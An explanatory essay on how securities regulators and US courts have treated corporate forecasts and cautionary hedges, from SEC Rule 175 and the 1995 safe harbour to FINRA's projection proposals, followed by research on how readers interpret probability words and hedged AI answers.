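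In February 1973 the SEC announced that it would permit but not require forecasts. As Sommer described the plan, only companies with a record of earnings and some budgeting experience could include forecasts in their filings. They would have to state their assumptions, give reasonably definite figures or ranges, and keep the forecasts up to date. A company that made a forecast outside its filings would have to file it too. Companies would also have to publish a comparison of each forecast with the actual result, which Sommer thought was one of the surest ways to improve the integrity of forecasts.

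The SEC proposed detailed rules along these lines in 1975 but withdrew them a year later because of opposition. An advisory committee then recommended a lighter approach, and in 1979 the SEC adopted Rule 175. The rule is a safe harbour, meaning that it shields statements from liability if they meet set conditions. It covers forward-looking statements in a company's SEC filings, such as projections of earnings or management's plans. Anyone who sues over such a statement must show that the company made it without a reasonable basis or in bad faith. The SEC had worried that this burden "could be insurmountable" for investors, but accepted it because the courts let investors obtain evidence from the company.

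Rule 175 replaced a ban on forecasts with a test of the evidence behind them, which is much closer to a rule against speculation. A forecast can be wrong and still have had a reasonable basis. Companies didn't have to disclose their assumptions, although the SEC warned that a forecast might fail the test if they left out the important ones. At least one court also required a company to express its uncertainty to get the rule's protection. In 1982 a federal court in Connecticut refused to apply the safe harbour to an earnings forecast because the company had presented it as a certain fact.

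The SEC, which had once barred forecasts as clairvoyance, later required some of them. In 1989 it explained that companies had to disclose the effects they reasonably expected from trends and events they already knew about, such as the likely loss of an important contract. Predicting new trends remained optional.

Yet the 1994 review found that companies sued over forecasts rarely relied on Rule 175. The rule covered only statements in filings, and most of the lawsuits seemed to be about statements made elsewhere. Whether a forecast had a reasonable basis was also a question of fact, so a company usually couldn't get a weak case dismissed before the expensive exchange of evidence. Lawyers often advised clients not to make forecasts because doing so might create a duty to keep updating them. Some companies announced that they would no longer discuss future earnings with analysts.

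The SEC also cited three surveys suggesting that fear of lawsuits, "whether real or perceived", was discouraging forecasts. A venture capital association, an investor relations association and the American Stock Exchange conducted the surveys. The two associations, and the chief executives the exchange surveyed, had an interest in fewer lawsuits. Congress still found the complaint convincing. The report accompanying the 1995 reform found that fear of litigation had "muzzled" management, according to *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, a 1998 article by Rosen, a lawyer who defended companies in such cases.

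### What companies did after 1995

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a stronger safe harbour, which also covered many forecasts made outside filings, and made shareholder lawsuits harder to bring. Forecasts should then have become more common if lawsuits had been discouraging them, and less accurate if lawsuits had been keeping companies careful.

The SEC's *Report to the President and the Congress on the First Year* (1997) concluded that companies had been reluctant to disclose significantly more about the future than they had before the new law. The staff based this on conversations with company officers and lawyers and on their routine reviews of filings. Companies most often explained that they were waiting to see how courts would read the law and that shareholders could still sue them in state courts, where it might not protect them. Some also worried that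 a full list of warnings would be cumbersome and "water down" what they had to say.

In January 1997, Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complained that companies were adding warnings ("even more boilerplate") instead of communicating their forecasts more clearly. A law that rewards warnings can encourage companies to add them to what they were already saying. But the staff had reviewed only about a year of practice, with no court decisions on the new safe harbour, and described their conclusions as tentative.

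Rosen and three colleagues studied the filings of more than 60 companies on the New York Stock Exchange and two NASDAQ markets and also found little effect. They published the study in November 1997, when companies had had less than two years to adjust. It covered written filings, so it would have missed forecasts that executives made only in press releases or conversations with analysts. Rosen was also arguing for a further law to move these lawsuits out of state courts, and a finding that the 1995 Act had failed supported his case.

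Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, reached a different conclusion. They studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical firms before and after the Act. Significantly more of the firms issued earnings or sales forecasts afterwards, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at firms that had faced a higher risk of being sued. Neither the size of forecast errors nor their bias towards optimism or pessimism changed significantly.

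Rosen criticised an early version of this study for naming no companies and quoting no documents, which left others unable to check it. That is a fair complaint about transparency, but it doesn't show that the result was wrong. Both studies may be right. Congress had singled out technology companies with volatile earnings as especially exposed to lawsuits, so they had the most to gain from the Act, and a broader sample of 60 could easily miss a change concentrated among them. In 2002, the Bureau of National Affairs' *Safe Harbor 2001 Scorecard*, a review from Rosen's law firm, still found it unclear whether companies were taking full advantage of the safe harbour.

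Johnson and colleagues provide the best evidence of the three that legal risk had suppressed forecasts, mainly because they found a larger increase in forecasts at firms with a higher risk of being sued. An increase alone could simply reflect good market conditions, since share prices were rising strongly in 1996 and executives may be happier to make forecasts when they have good news. Market conditions would not so easily explain why the increase was larger at firms with more legal risk. They could explain part of the difference, though, if those firms' prospects had also improved the most or their investors were demanding more information.

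A stable average error also does not prove that forecasts stayed as good as before. Suppose 100 companies made forecasts before the Act and missed by 10% on average. After the Act, they missed by 8%, while 50 newcomers missed by 14%. The average would still be 10%, but the newcomers would be much less reliable. Careful newcomers could likewise hide a decline among the older forecasters. To separate these cases, researchers would have to follow the same companies over time and report the newcomers separately.

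Forecast error also doesn't measure honesty about doubt. If a company forecasts earnings of $2.00 a share and earns $1.80, the error is 20 cents whether it called the forecast "certain" or "our best guess". To check calibration, researchers would need companies to give ranges or probabilities, so they could count how often results fell inside the ranges. The finding is still evidence against the fear that companies would guess wildly once the legal threat weakened, at least in these three industries.

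State lawsuits probably hid some of the Act's effect. Rosen reported at least 104 securities class actions in state courts in the two years after the Act passed. The SEC staff found that failed forecasts were the only complaint in 25% of the state cases without a matching federal lawsuit, compared with 12% of federal cases. Companies that feared such cases still had a reason to withhold forecasts, and Rosen conceded that no empirical method could separate that fear from other influences.

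Most importantly, these studies measure the effects of reducing legal risk, rather than of lifting the ban, which had ended some twenty years earlier. The lesson from the 1970s is less precise. When the SEC allowed forecasts, many companies still left them out because they could be sued for a wrong forecast but usually not for silence. Allowing honest uncertainty may therefore achieve little if saying nothing still carries a lower risk of penalty.

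### The same argument over brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that regulates American brokers, has kept a similar ban for much longer. Its Rule 2210 generally prohibits brokers from predicting or projecting investment performance in their communications. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), the ban is intended to protect investors who may not understand the risks and limitations of projections, which echoes the SEC's earlier concern about unsophisticated readers. The rule also bans any "exaggerated or unwarranted claim, opinion or forecast", so it restricts poorly supported statements separately from projections as a type.

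FINRA already allowed several exceptions. Brokers could offer a calculator that showed how savings would grow at an assumed rate of return, provided it didn't estimate how likely that rate was. They could also offer interactive tools that estimated the probability of various outcomes, under separate rules that required them to explain each tool's method and main assumptions. Research reports could give a target price for a share if the target had a reasonable basis and the report disclosed the valuation method and the risks.

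The first of these exceptions is awkward because a calculator can show a customer savings growing at 8% a year but is not allowed to indicate whether 8% is likely. The exception keeps speculation out of the arithmetic by leaving that judgment, the most useful one, to the customer, as Heller's defence of the SEC ban had done.

FINRA's rules for brokers were also inconsistent with the SEC's rules for investment advisers, who could give clients projections subject to conditions. An investor might therefore get a projection from an adviser but not from a broker selling the same product. Large investors in particular wanted brokers' projections to compare with their own. FINRA proposed a limited exception in 2017, then a new one in November 2023 for institutions and certain wealthy or expert investors. SEC staff approved the second on 19 July 2024, but a week later the SEC put the approval on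 hold so it could review the decision.

In February 2026 FINRA proposed a broader exception that would no longer limit projections to certain types of investor. Brokers would need procedures to ensure that a projection was relevant to the likely finances and goals of its intended audience. FINRA said this would generally rule out projections in mass advertising. It also called the requirement of a reasonable basis "foundational", because a projection without one might rest on guesswork.

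Four months later, FINRA removed that requirement from the proposal. A FINRA lawyer explained the change in a letter to the SEC on 30 June (Savage, 2026).

| Express condition | November 2023 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only certain classes of investor may receive projections | Yes | No | No |
| The broker has a reasonable basis for the assumptions | Yes | Yes | No |
| The broker explains the assumptions, risks and limitations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
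| The broker gives reasons why results might differ | Yes | Yes | No |
| The broker states whether the figure allows for fees | Yes | Yes | No |
| The broker states that the figure is hypothetical, with no guarantee | Yes | No | No |

Brokers and fund companies had objected that the reasonable-basis condition duplicated other rules and would be hard to meet when a projection came from someone else, such as a fund manager who wouldn't share the underlying data. Savage replied that Rule 2210 already required a sound basis for evaluating the facts and prohibited unwarranted forecasts. FINRA couldn't think of a projection that would meet those standards without a reasonable basis. It dropped the two disclosure conditions for a similar reason, arguing that the general ban on misleading statements might require different disclosures in different cases.

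If FINRA enforces the general standards as Savage described, removing the express condition may change little. But brokers can see from an express condition what to check before sending a projection, whereas a general ban on misleading statements leaves more to judgment. The change may also affect how much checking brokers do. In February FINRA said that a broker who suspected that another firm's model or software was unsound must investigate and not use it without reasonable assurance that it was sound. In June Savage wrote that brokers wouldn't generally have to verify all the assumptions behind another firm's projection, though they should evaluate its source and whether the available information supported it. FINRA added a requirement to keep records of each projection's source, which would help an investigator trace a bad projection but wouldn't establish that a projection was sound.

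According to Savage's summary, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators, asked FINRA to allow projections to retail investors only alongside a recommendation, since brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. NASAA also wanted brokers' procedures to ensure that retail investors who received projections had the expertise and resources to understand them. Savage rejected the first request because the general standards would protect customers even without a recommendation. On the second, he said that FINRA intended projections to go only to investors with the necessary expertise and resources.

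NASAA had a point about the text. FINRA's condition refers to an investor's likely finances and goals, and the standard of expertise appears only in FINRA's explanations. A retired customer might have the goals a projection addresses but not understand its assumptions. A broker who read only the rule could miss the restriction FINRA relied on to answer NASAA.

The SEC opened formal proceedings in May 2026 to decide whether to approve the change, and it had not decided when Savage wrote. Approval would keep the general ban on projections but widen the exception for brokers who met the conditions. Those conditions don't include the comparison of forecasts with results that the SEC planned in 1973, so a customer could learn what a broker assumed without learning how often the broker's earlier projections were right.

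## Court decisions: when a warning protects a forecast

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that can protect companies from liability for their forecasts if they attach warnings. Judges have since had to decide which warnings are good enough, and so which hedges inform investors and which add nothing.

### The safe harbour and the doctrine behind it

The safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act applies when private investors sue over a forward-looking statement. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, a company can escape liability in any of three ways:

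- It identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the result materially different.
- The statement was immaterial, meaning that a reasonable investor would not have thought it important.
- The investors fail to prove that an executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

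The third route is the most generous. It can protect an executive who carelessly issues a forecast with no warning, because the executive didn't know the forecast was false. The 1995 Act can therefore protect speculation if the speaker doesn't realise it is speculation. Rule 175, the SEC's earlier safe harbour, had required a forecast to have a reasonable basis.

The Act does not protect forecasts made in initial public offerings, when a company first sells shares to the public, or in tender offers, when someone offers to buy shares directly from their holders. It also does not cover forecasts in formal financial statements, or forecasts by companies that issue penny stocks or had certain convictions or securities violations in the previous three years. The exclusion for initial offerings makes sense because investors often have no record of the company's earlier forecasts. The Act protects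 companies only from private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring its own case.

The first route draws on an older doctrine that judges called "bespeaks caution". *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (Horwich, 2010) explains that, under one version, a forecast is no longer material if the document warns investors about it clearly enough, so an error in it can't support a claim. In a 1993 case over bonds for one of Donald Trump's casinos, a federal appeals court found that the prospectus's warnings "served to negate any potentially misleading effect" of its projections. Courts still use the doctrine where the Act doesn't apply, as in tender offers.

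Courts applying the doctrine are right to consider the whole document instead of one optimistic sentence. But if the warnings made a forecast immaterial, the company would have had little reason to print it. A good warning usually makes readers trust a forecast less without making them ignore it, and a rule based only on whether the forecast is material can't account for that difference.

### What a warning has to mention

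Ivax, a maker of generic drugs, lost money in the second quarter of 1996. In August its chairman announced that "the challenges unique to this period in our history are now behind us", and the shares rose. On 30 September, the last day of the third quarter, the company forecast a loss of $43 million. In November it reported a loss of $179 million, including $104 million from writing down goodwill, the amount recorded in a company's accounts when it buys businesses for more than their assets are worth. Ivax had not mentioned a possible writedown in either of its earlier press releases, and investors sued.

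Ivax won *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (1999) in the Eleventh Circuit, one of the federal courts of appeals. These courts can disagree with one another until the Supreme Court settles the matter. The judges treated "now behind us" as a forecast despite its present tense, because only later events could show whether it was true. Ivax had warned about competition, falling drug prices and a bank loan whose terms it had broken, among other risks. The Act requires companies to warn of "important factors", not all of them, so Ivax didn't have to name the one that caused the trouble. The judges thought that warning an investor of risks of similar significance gave her enough notice.

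Nobody can list every risk in advance, so some limit of this kind is necessary, but its application to Ivax is harder to defend. The court didn't identify which of the listed risks was comparable to a $104 million writedown. In its September press release, Ivax also told readers that the loss might differ from the forecast "by as much as several million dollars". The actual loss was $136 million larger than forecast, or $32 million larger without the writedown. Ivax gave a range, as a calibrated speaker does, but the range was far too narrow. One miss can't prove poor calibration, but anyone who relied on that range would have been better off without it.

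The next decision was stricter. In November 2001 Baxter International, a manufacturer of medical products, told investors to expect sales growth in the "low teens" for 2002. It called this and other targets "commitments". Judge Frank Easterbrook found the word strange, since no company can make its customers buy more. When Baxter published disappointing results in July 2002, its shares fell from $43 to $32. Investors claimed that it had kept quiet about several problems, including the closure of plants that were its main source of low-cost dialysis products and a sterility failure that had cost it more than $10 million.

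In *Asher, Brian v. Baxter Int'l Inc* (2004), the Seventh Circuit considered a warning in which Baxter had listed more than a dozen risks, from interest rates to particular models of dialyzer. The judges agreed that the warning was not boilerplate, because it included details about Baxter's business, but they refused to dismiss the case. A warning had to cover the principal risks at the time of the forecast. Otherwise, any company could list its lines of business, say that each might have problems, and be protected "even if a precipice was in sight". Baxter had also left its wording unchanged after the plants closed and the sterility failure occurred, which raised the possibility that it had "made projections more certain than its internal estimates at the time warranted".

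That describes false confidence well, and it shows that a speaker can be falsely confident even with a long list of hedges. The court only let the investors look for evidence that Baxter had done this, and Baxter could still have won by showing that its list had included the major risks.

Easterbrook also said Baxter could have improved its warning by giving a range for sales growth, such as 8% to 18%, and the probability that growth would fall below 10%. He was sure that Baxter had some internal estimate of this kind, but the Act didn't require the company to publish it. He reasoned that detailed assumptions could help Baxter's rivals, and that complicated requirements might lead companies to "shut up". Some uncertainties also don't fit a confidence interval, such as whether Congress would pay for prescription drugs under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

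The worry that companies will stay silent is reasonable, because many withheld forecasts even after the SEC allowed them. The other two objections are weaker. A range for sales growth reveals much less to a rival than one of Easterbrook's examples, the lowest price Baxter would accept from a customer. A company that can't put odds on a vote in Congress can still publish one forecast for each outcome.

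In *High Court Should Review Ruling on Securities Fraud “Safe Harbor”*, De Simone, Ingber and Creutz objected that *Asher* appeared to conflict with other circuits' decisions. Some commentators feared that companies would stop making forecasts if they couldn't get lawsuits dismissed early. A 2007 article from the law firm Paul, Weiss concluded that fears of the safe harbour's demise had not come true. According to the article, *Asher* requires further evidence unless the warning named the risk that occurred. This is stricter than Easterbrook's opinion, in which he wrote that companies don't have to anticipate everything that might go wrong.

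The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took up the safe harbour in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010). American Express owned a large portfolio of risky bonds and collateralized debt obligations, securities that pay out from a pool of debts. It lost $182 million on the portfolio in the first quarter of 2001 and forecast "substantially lower" losses for the rest of the year. In early May its chief executive learned that more losses were coming, though nobody yet knew how large. The company repeated its forecast in a quarterly report on 15 May, with a warning about "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector". In July it wrote the portfolio down by $826 million.

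The judges thought this warning was close to boilerplate, according to Cydney Posner of the law firm Cooley. American Express had in effect told investors that its portfolio would lose money if it deteriorated. The company had also used the same words before it learned of the new trouble, so it could hardly have tailored them to the situation in May.

American Express won anyway, because the investors hadn't made a strong enough case that its executives knew the forecast was false. The company was trying to find out how much it would lose, and the investors had suggested no motive for deceiving them. The judges called it a "close case" (Paul, Weiss, 2010). But the company could have been more honest without knowing the size of the losses. It could have written, "We expect further losses on these investments and can't yet estimate them," which would have told investors much more than the warning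 did.

The decision also accepted hedge words as labels for forecasts. The Act's first route covers only statements that a company identifies as forward-looking, and the investors argued that American Express should have labelled its forecast or put it in a separate section. The judges found it enough that the company had explained that words like "expect" and "should" marked its forecasts. A house style that banned those words would remove the labels that companies use to claim protection.

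### Risks that have already happened

In *Slayton*, the SEC argued that a warning about "potential" deterioration was misleading because the company knew of actual deterioration. The judges accepted the principle but thought the investors hadn't shown that the risk had already materialised. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. later adopted a similar principle. According to JD Supra's summary, warnings that fail to account for historical facts cannot be meaningful.

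In its annual report for 2016, Facebook told investors that improper access to users' data could harm its business. By then it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on its users. When the extent of this became public in 2018, the share price fell and investors sued. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let them proceed with their claim that Facebook had presented improper access as a hypothetical risk when it had already happened. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court. SIFMA (2024), a securities industry association, supported the appeal and said the ruling would harm many of its members. The Supreme Court heard the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stood.

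Facebook argued that a company doesn't have to mention a past incident in its warnings if it knows of no further harm the incident might cause. The word "could" doesn't always imply that something has never happened. A driver who says "I could get a parking ticket" may have had several, although someone who says "The dam could burst" does imply that it hasn't burst yet. Facebook's warning was more like the driver's remark, because data can be misused repeatedly. Even so, investors would judge the risk differently if they knew that a serious case had already occurred, and the company could have told them so in one sentence.

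In cases like this, the problem is that the hedge conceals an incident that had already happened. Deleting "could" from "improper access could harm our business" would produce a flat prediction of harm, which Facebook might not have had grounds to make. An accurate version would say that the incident had happened and hedge only its consequences.

### Opinions that imply a basis

Omnicare, the largest provider of pharmacy services to nursing-home residents in the United States, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. CaseBriefsCo's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* describes some caveats the company added, including a mention that several states had taken action against drug manufacturers for payments to pharmacies. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers, and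 investors sued over the statements.

The investors relied on an older law, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It can make a company liable for a false statement in the documents it files to offer securities to the public, even if nobody intended to deceive. The Sixth Circuit had ruled that Omnicare's opinions could be untrue statements of fact simply because they were wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) rejected this but held that an opinion could still mislead investors if the company left out important facts about the opinion's basis. According to Debevoise's *In Omnicare, the Supreme Court Clarifies When Statements of Opinion Are Actionable* (2015), a company can therefore be liable if it didn't believe its opinion, or if such an omission would mislead a reasonable person.

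Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the Court's opinion, gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful. If the company never consulted a lawyer, the statement could be misleading even if sincere, because investors would expect the company to have taken legal advice first. But a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that counts against its opinion, Kagan wrote, since reasonable investors know that opinions often rest on mixed evidence. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had left out anything that mattered in context.

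"We believe" is what Prince and colleagues call a shield. Under *Omnicare*, a company that says "we believe our contracts are legal" doesn't guarantee that they are, but it still implies that it has looked into the question properly. If an editor deleted "we believe", Omnicare would be stating as fact that its contracts were legal, and it could be liable for an honest mistake.

### Forecasts the speaker knows to be false

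Suppose a chief executive forecasts profits of $100 million while privately expecting $60 million. She also publishes an accurate list of all the major reasons profits might fall short. Investors can prove that she didn't believe her forecast, so she can't use the third route. Courts and scholars disagree about whether her warnings still protect her under the first route.

Horwich argues that good warnings protect even a forecast the speaker knew was false. Congress joined the routes with "or" and, in its report on the Act, told judges not to examine the speaker's state of mind when they assess the warnings. The third route already protects every forecast that investors can't prove to be knowingly false, so if proof of knowledge also defeated the first route, good warnings would add almost no protection. Horwich concedes that there may be policy reasons for a different rule but thinks Congress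 chose this one.

The Eleventh Circuit read the Act the same way in *Harris*. The investors wanted to add evidence that Ivax had known in September that it needed a writedown, but the judges refused because the company's knowledge made no difference if its warnings were adequate. The SEC supported the investors' request for a rehearing, arguing that a warning can't be meaningful if the company knowingly omits a fact that "dwarfs" the risks it lists. The judges replied in a two-paragraph order, *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (2000), that nobody had made this argument earlier and that they had not considered it.

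Other courts have looked at what the speaker knew. Horwich found that some treated this knowledge as relevant even when the warnings were good, while others held that a warning could not be meaningful if the speaker knew the forecast was false. The judges in *Slayton* called the omission of known risks a "thorny issue". Congress had told them not to ask what the company knew, yet they had to judge which risks were realistic when the company made the forecast. They left the question open and suggested that Congress might give further guidance.

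The practical argument for ignoring what a company knew is that investors can easily allege knowledge, and the company then faces an expensive search through its files. This problem seems manageable, since the judges in *Slayton* examined the allegations of knowledge and dismissed the case without such a search. But the case was close, and a company can't count on winning a close case.

Horwich has the better reading of the statute, but the executive in the example is still dishonest. She warns investors about what could go wrong, and by giving her forecast she tells them that she doesn't expect it to. A longer list of risks wouldn't correct that. The SEC's argument in *Harris* wouldn't apply to her, because she has left no important fact out of her warnings. It would apply to Ivax if the company did know that a writedown was coming.

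### Warnings written for lawyers

Companies have good reason to list too many risks, because adding a warning takes little effort and omitting one could lose them the first route in court. *Asher* should discourage this, because a long list doesn't help if it omits the principal risks. But a company that isn't sure which risks a judge will consider important may still list everything, and *Harris* encourages this because a warning about any risk of similar significance to the one that occurred is enough.

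The Act isn't the only cause, because the SEC requires risk warnings too. Corporate Compliance Insights traces the requirement to 1964, when the agency advised companies offering "speculative" securities to summarise the main risks in "short, concise paragraphs". In 2005 the SEC extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the agency, was one of its five commissioners at the time.

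In February 2026 Atkins complained about lists of generic risks that companies write mainly with lawsuits in mind. He suggested a new safe harbour to protect companies that leave out risks common to most businesses. Supporters hope for shorter filings and fewer weak lawsuits. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) warns that investors might be less prepared for foreseeable disruptions that affect many companies at once.

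The US Chamber of Commerce supports a safe harbour of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's national wealth fund, told the SEC that when a risk is common to many companies, investors most need to know how each one is exposed and what it plans to do. A war might affect every airline, for example, but it would do much more harm to one that buys all its fuel from the war zone. A safe harbour that covered "war" as a general risk could let that airline leave out where it buys its fuel. The SEC could avoid this by letting companies omit only the general risk and still requiring them to disclose any unusual exposure.

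Nasdaq, which runs a stock exchange, instead wants the SEC's rules to state that risk factors concern only the future. This would help companies in Facebook's position, who could then argue that the word "could" implies nothing about the past. But it would make the warnings less informative, because readers could no longer assume that a risk described as possible hadn't already happened to the company.

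The SEC asked for ideas about its disclosure rules and accepted comments until 13 April 2026. This request was not a proposed rule, although a law-firm summary on JD Supra is titled *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*. In November the SEC (2026) proposed a rule to reduce what companies disclose about executives' pay, but by early December it had apparently not formally proposed one on risk factors.

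### What the cases distinguish

Together, the decisions distinguish four faults that a rule against "speculative language" would probably treat as one. The table illustrates each fault with a company that forecasts 10% sales growth.

| Fault | Example | Does the 1995 Act protect the company from investors? |
|---|---|---|
| No basis | Nobody at the company has estimated next year's sales. | Yes, with a meaningful warning. Without one, yes unless an executive knew there was no basis. |
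| Insincerity | The chief executive privately expects 3%. | Courts disagree if the warning is good. Otherwise no, if investors can prove it. |
| Vague warning | "Conditions may change." | Not through the warning, but still yes unless an executive knew the forecast was misleading. |
| Present fact presented as a risk | "We could lose our largest customer", who left last week. | The warning gives no protection. If executives knew about the customer, they may have known that the forecast was misleading too. |

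Hedge words don't show whether a forecast has any of these faults. "We expect 10% growth" could come from a careful estimate, a guess or a lie. A company that guessed needs to make an estimate, and one that lied needs to publish the figure it believes. One that left out the main risks should name them, and one whose customer has already left should report that.

These distinctions are more useful for thinking about honesty than the case outcomes. The Act determines who pays when a forecast fails, and Congress designed it to protect speakers so that they would say more. American Express won with a warning that the judges considered almost worthless, and Ivax won after missing its own range by a wide margin. Neither result means the company expressed its uncertainty well. A company can also meet the Act's requirements without giving a probability, although its investors may need one to decide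 what to do.

The law also relies on expert readers. When Baxter's executives spoke to analysts, they did not direct them to the full warning in the annual report, although the Act requires this for spoken forecasts. The court excused the omission because the investors claimed to have relied on the share price rather than on anything Baxter said. It reasoned that if professional traders had factored the forecast into the price, they had factored in the warning too. Someone who has to act on a single hedged sentence has no expert readers to take the full warning into account for them.

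## Experiments on readers: how people act on hedged statements

A warning that a drug "may damage the liver" helps a patient decide whether to take it only if she understands roughly how much doubt "may" expresses and takes that doubt into account. Psychologists have studied for decades how people understand such words, mostly using forecasts by human experts. Experiments on how people act on hedged answers from AI systems are much newer.

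### What people take "likely" to mean

"Likely" may mean a chance of at least 50% to one reader and at least 75% to another. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, reports that people disagree considerably about what such words mean, though each person tends to interpret a given word consistently. Some studies dispute that consistency, because context also affects interpretation. People seem to consider how common an event is, so "a delay is likely" could suggest a higher probability for a train that is often late than for one that is usually on time.

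Readers interpret some hedges more consistently than others. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which people agreed enough on the meanings of "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to support a standard scale. "Possible" had the widest spread of any common term, with some people putting it near 0% and others near 50%. "May" expresses much the same idea and probably has the same problem. A ban on "may" and "possibly" would therefore remove some of the least informative hedges, but extending it to "likely" would remove some of the more informative ones.

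*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) used judgments from more than 300 people to assign numbers to 115 expressions of uncertainty. A developer could use such a list to choose an AI system's wording, but readers may still interpret the same word differently. If half of them read a word as 50% and half as 80%, a system that uses it for the average, 65%, will mislead everyone.

A hedge that readers misunderstand can be worse than no hedge. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true and the writer calls it "very likely", but the reader takes that to mean 65%. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the misreading adds (0.90 − 0.65)², or about 0.063. If the writer had left out the hedge and the reader had taken the claim as certain, the error would have added only (1 − 0.90)², or 0.010. Hedges do better on weaker claims. If the writer calls a 70% claim "likely" and the reader takes that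 as 60%, the misreading adds 0.010, compared with 0.090 for an unhedged claim taken as certain. So the case for deleting hedges is strongest for nearly certain claims, where a hedge can easily make readers discount the claim more than the writer intended.

### Defining the words instead of banning them

Two institutions have dealt with this problem by giving the words fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a scale of likelihood terms for its reports. US Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for intelligence analysts, defines seven levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the IPCC's scale with those of NATO and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Between them, these three scales and the US directive give "likely"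 four official ranges.

| Scale | "Likely" | Next level up |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | "Very likely", 90–100% |
| EFSA | 66–90% | "Very likely", 90–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | "Highly likely", more than 90% |
| Directive 203 | 55–80% | "Very likely", 80–95% |

An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but an IPCC author would not. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an author could describe a 95% chance as either "likely" or "very likely".

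*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that readers mostly didn't apply the IPCC's definitions of probability terms. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which reviews this and later work by the same group, people's numerical interpretations often disagreed with the IPCC's table, and giving them the table helped only slightly. They also underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones, so a reader could plausibly take "very likely" to mean 65%.

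Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the test on 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Again, people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, people's estimates moved closer to the official meanings, and this pattern was stable across the samples.

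The terms in Directive 203 gave similar results when *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested them on 924 people in four formats. One group saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", another could click to open the full table, a third could hover over a word to see its range, and a control group saw only the words. The researchers measured how far each person's own range for a term overlapped with the directive's. The average overlap was 66% with brackets and 32% in the control group, and the other two formats brought no substantial improvement. People scored lower if their range was narrower than the official one, even if it fell entirely inside it. A re-analysis, *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, corrected for this. Agreement rose in every group, and the format made about as much difference as before.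 The re-analysis also describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which NATO's numerical ranges, with or without its words beside them, worked better than the words alone.

Part of this improvement is trivial, since someone who has just read "05–20%" can copy it into the answer box. But that reader has at least seen the right number, while most people who could have clicked on a table apparently didn't. The experiments don't show whether people with the right number make better decisions.

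Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC print numerical ranges beside its probability terms and let authors narrow them when the data allow. For example, "likely" might mean 60–85% by default, but an author with better evidence could write "likely (65–75%)". Banning the word and requiring the range would lose very little.

### Hedged answers about medicine

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Some of these participants saw only answers without hedges. Others saw hedges on a randomly chosen half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but I would guess that…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). All participants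 could search the internet, and those who saw AI answers could also open the linked sources.

| What participants saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Flat answers | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges on half | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

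First-person hedges raised people's overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with flat answers, which was statistically significant. Impersonal hedges raised it by 4 points, which could have been due to chance. An exploratory analysis suggested that most of the gain came from questions the AI got wrong. Even with first-person hedges, though, people did much worse on those questions than people who saw no AI answers.

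The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they could not have shown anyone which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, participants were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those with an unhedged one, a difference that wasn't significant. The hedges therefore seem to have helped mainly by making people more cautious about the AI in general, which was a good response because the AI was wrong half the time.

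Hedging would be less useful with a more accurate system. When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group were right about 8 percentage points more often if its answer was hedged, and when it was right, about 4 points less often. On those figures, a first-person hedge improves people's accuracy only if the answer has less than about a 70% chance of being right. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. Both thresholds are rough, because they rest on the exploratory analysis and the differences are small. But they suggest that a system that is right 95% of the time should hedge mainly on the answers it has reason to doubt, rather than at random.

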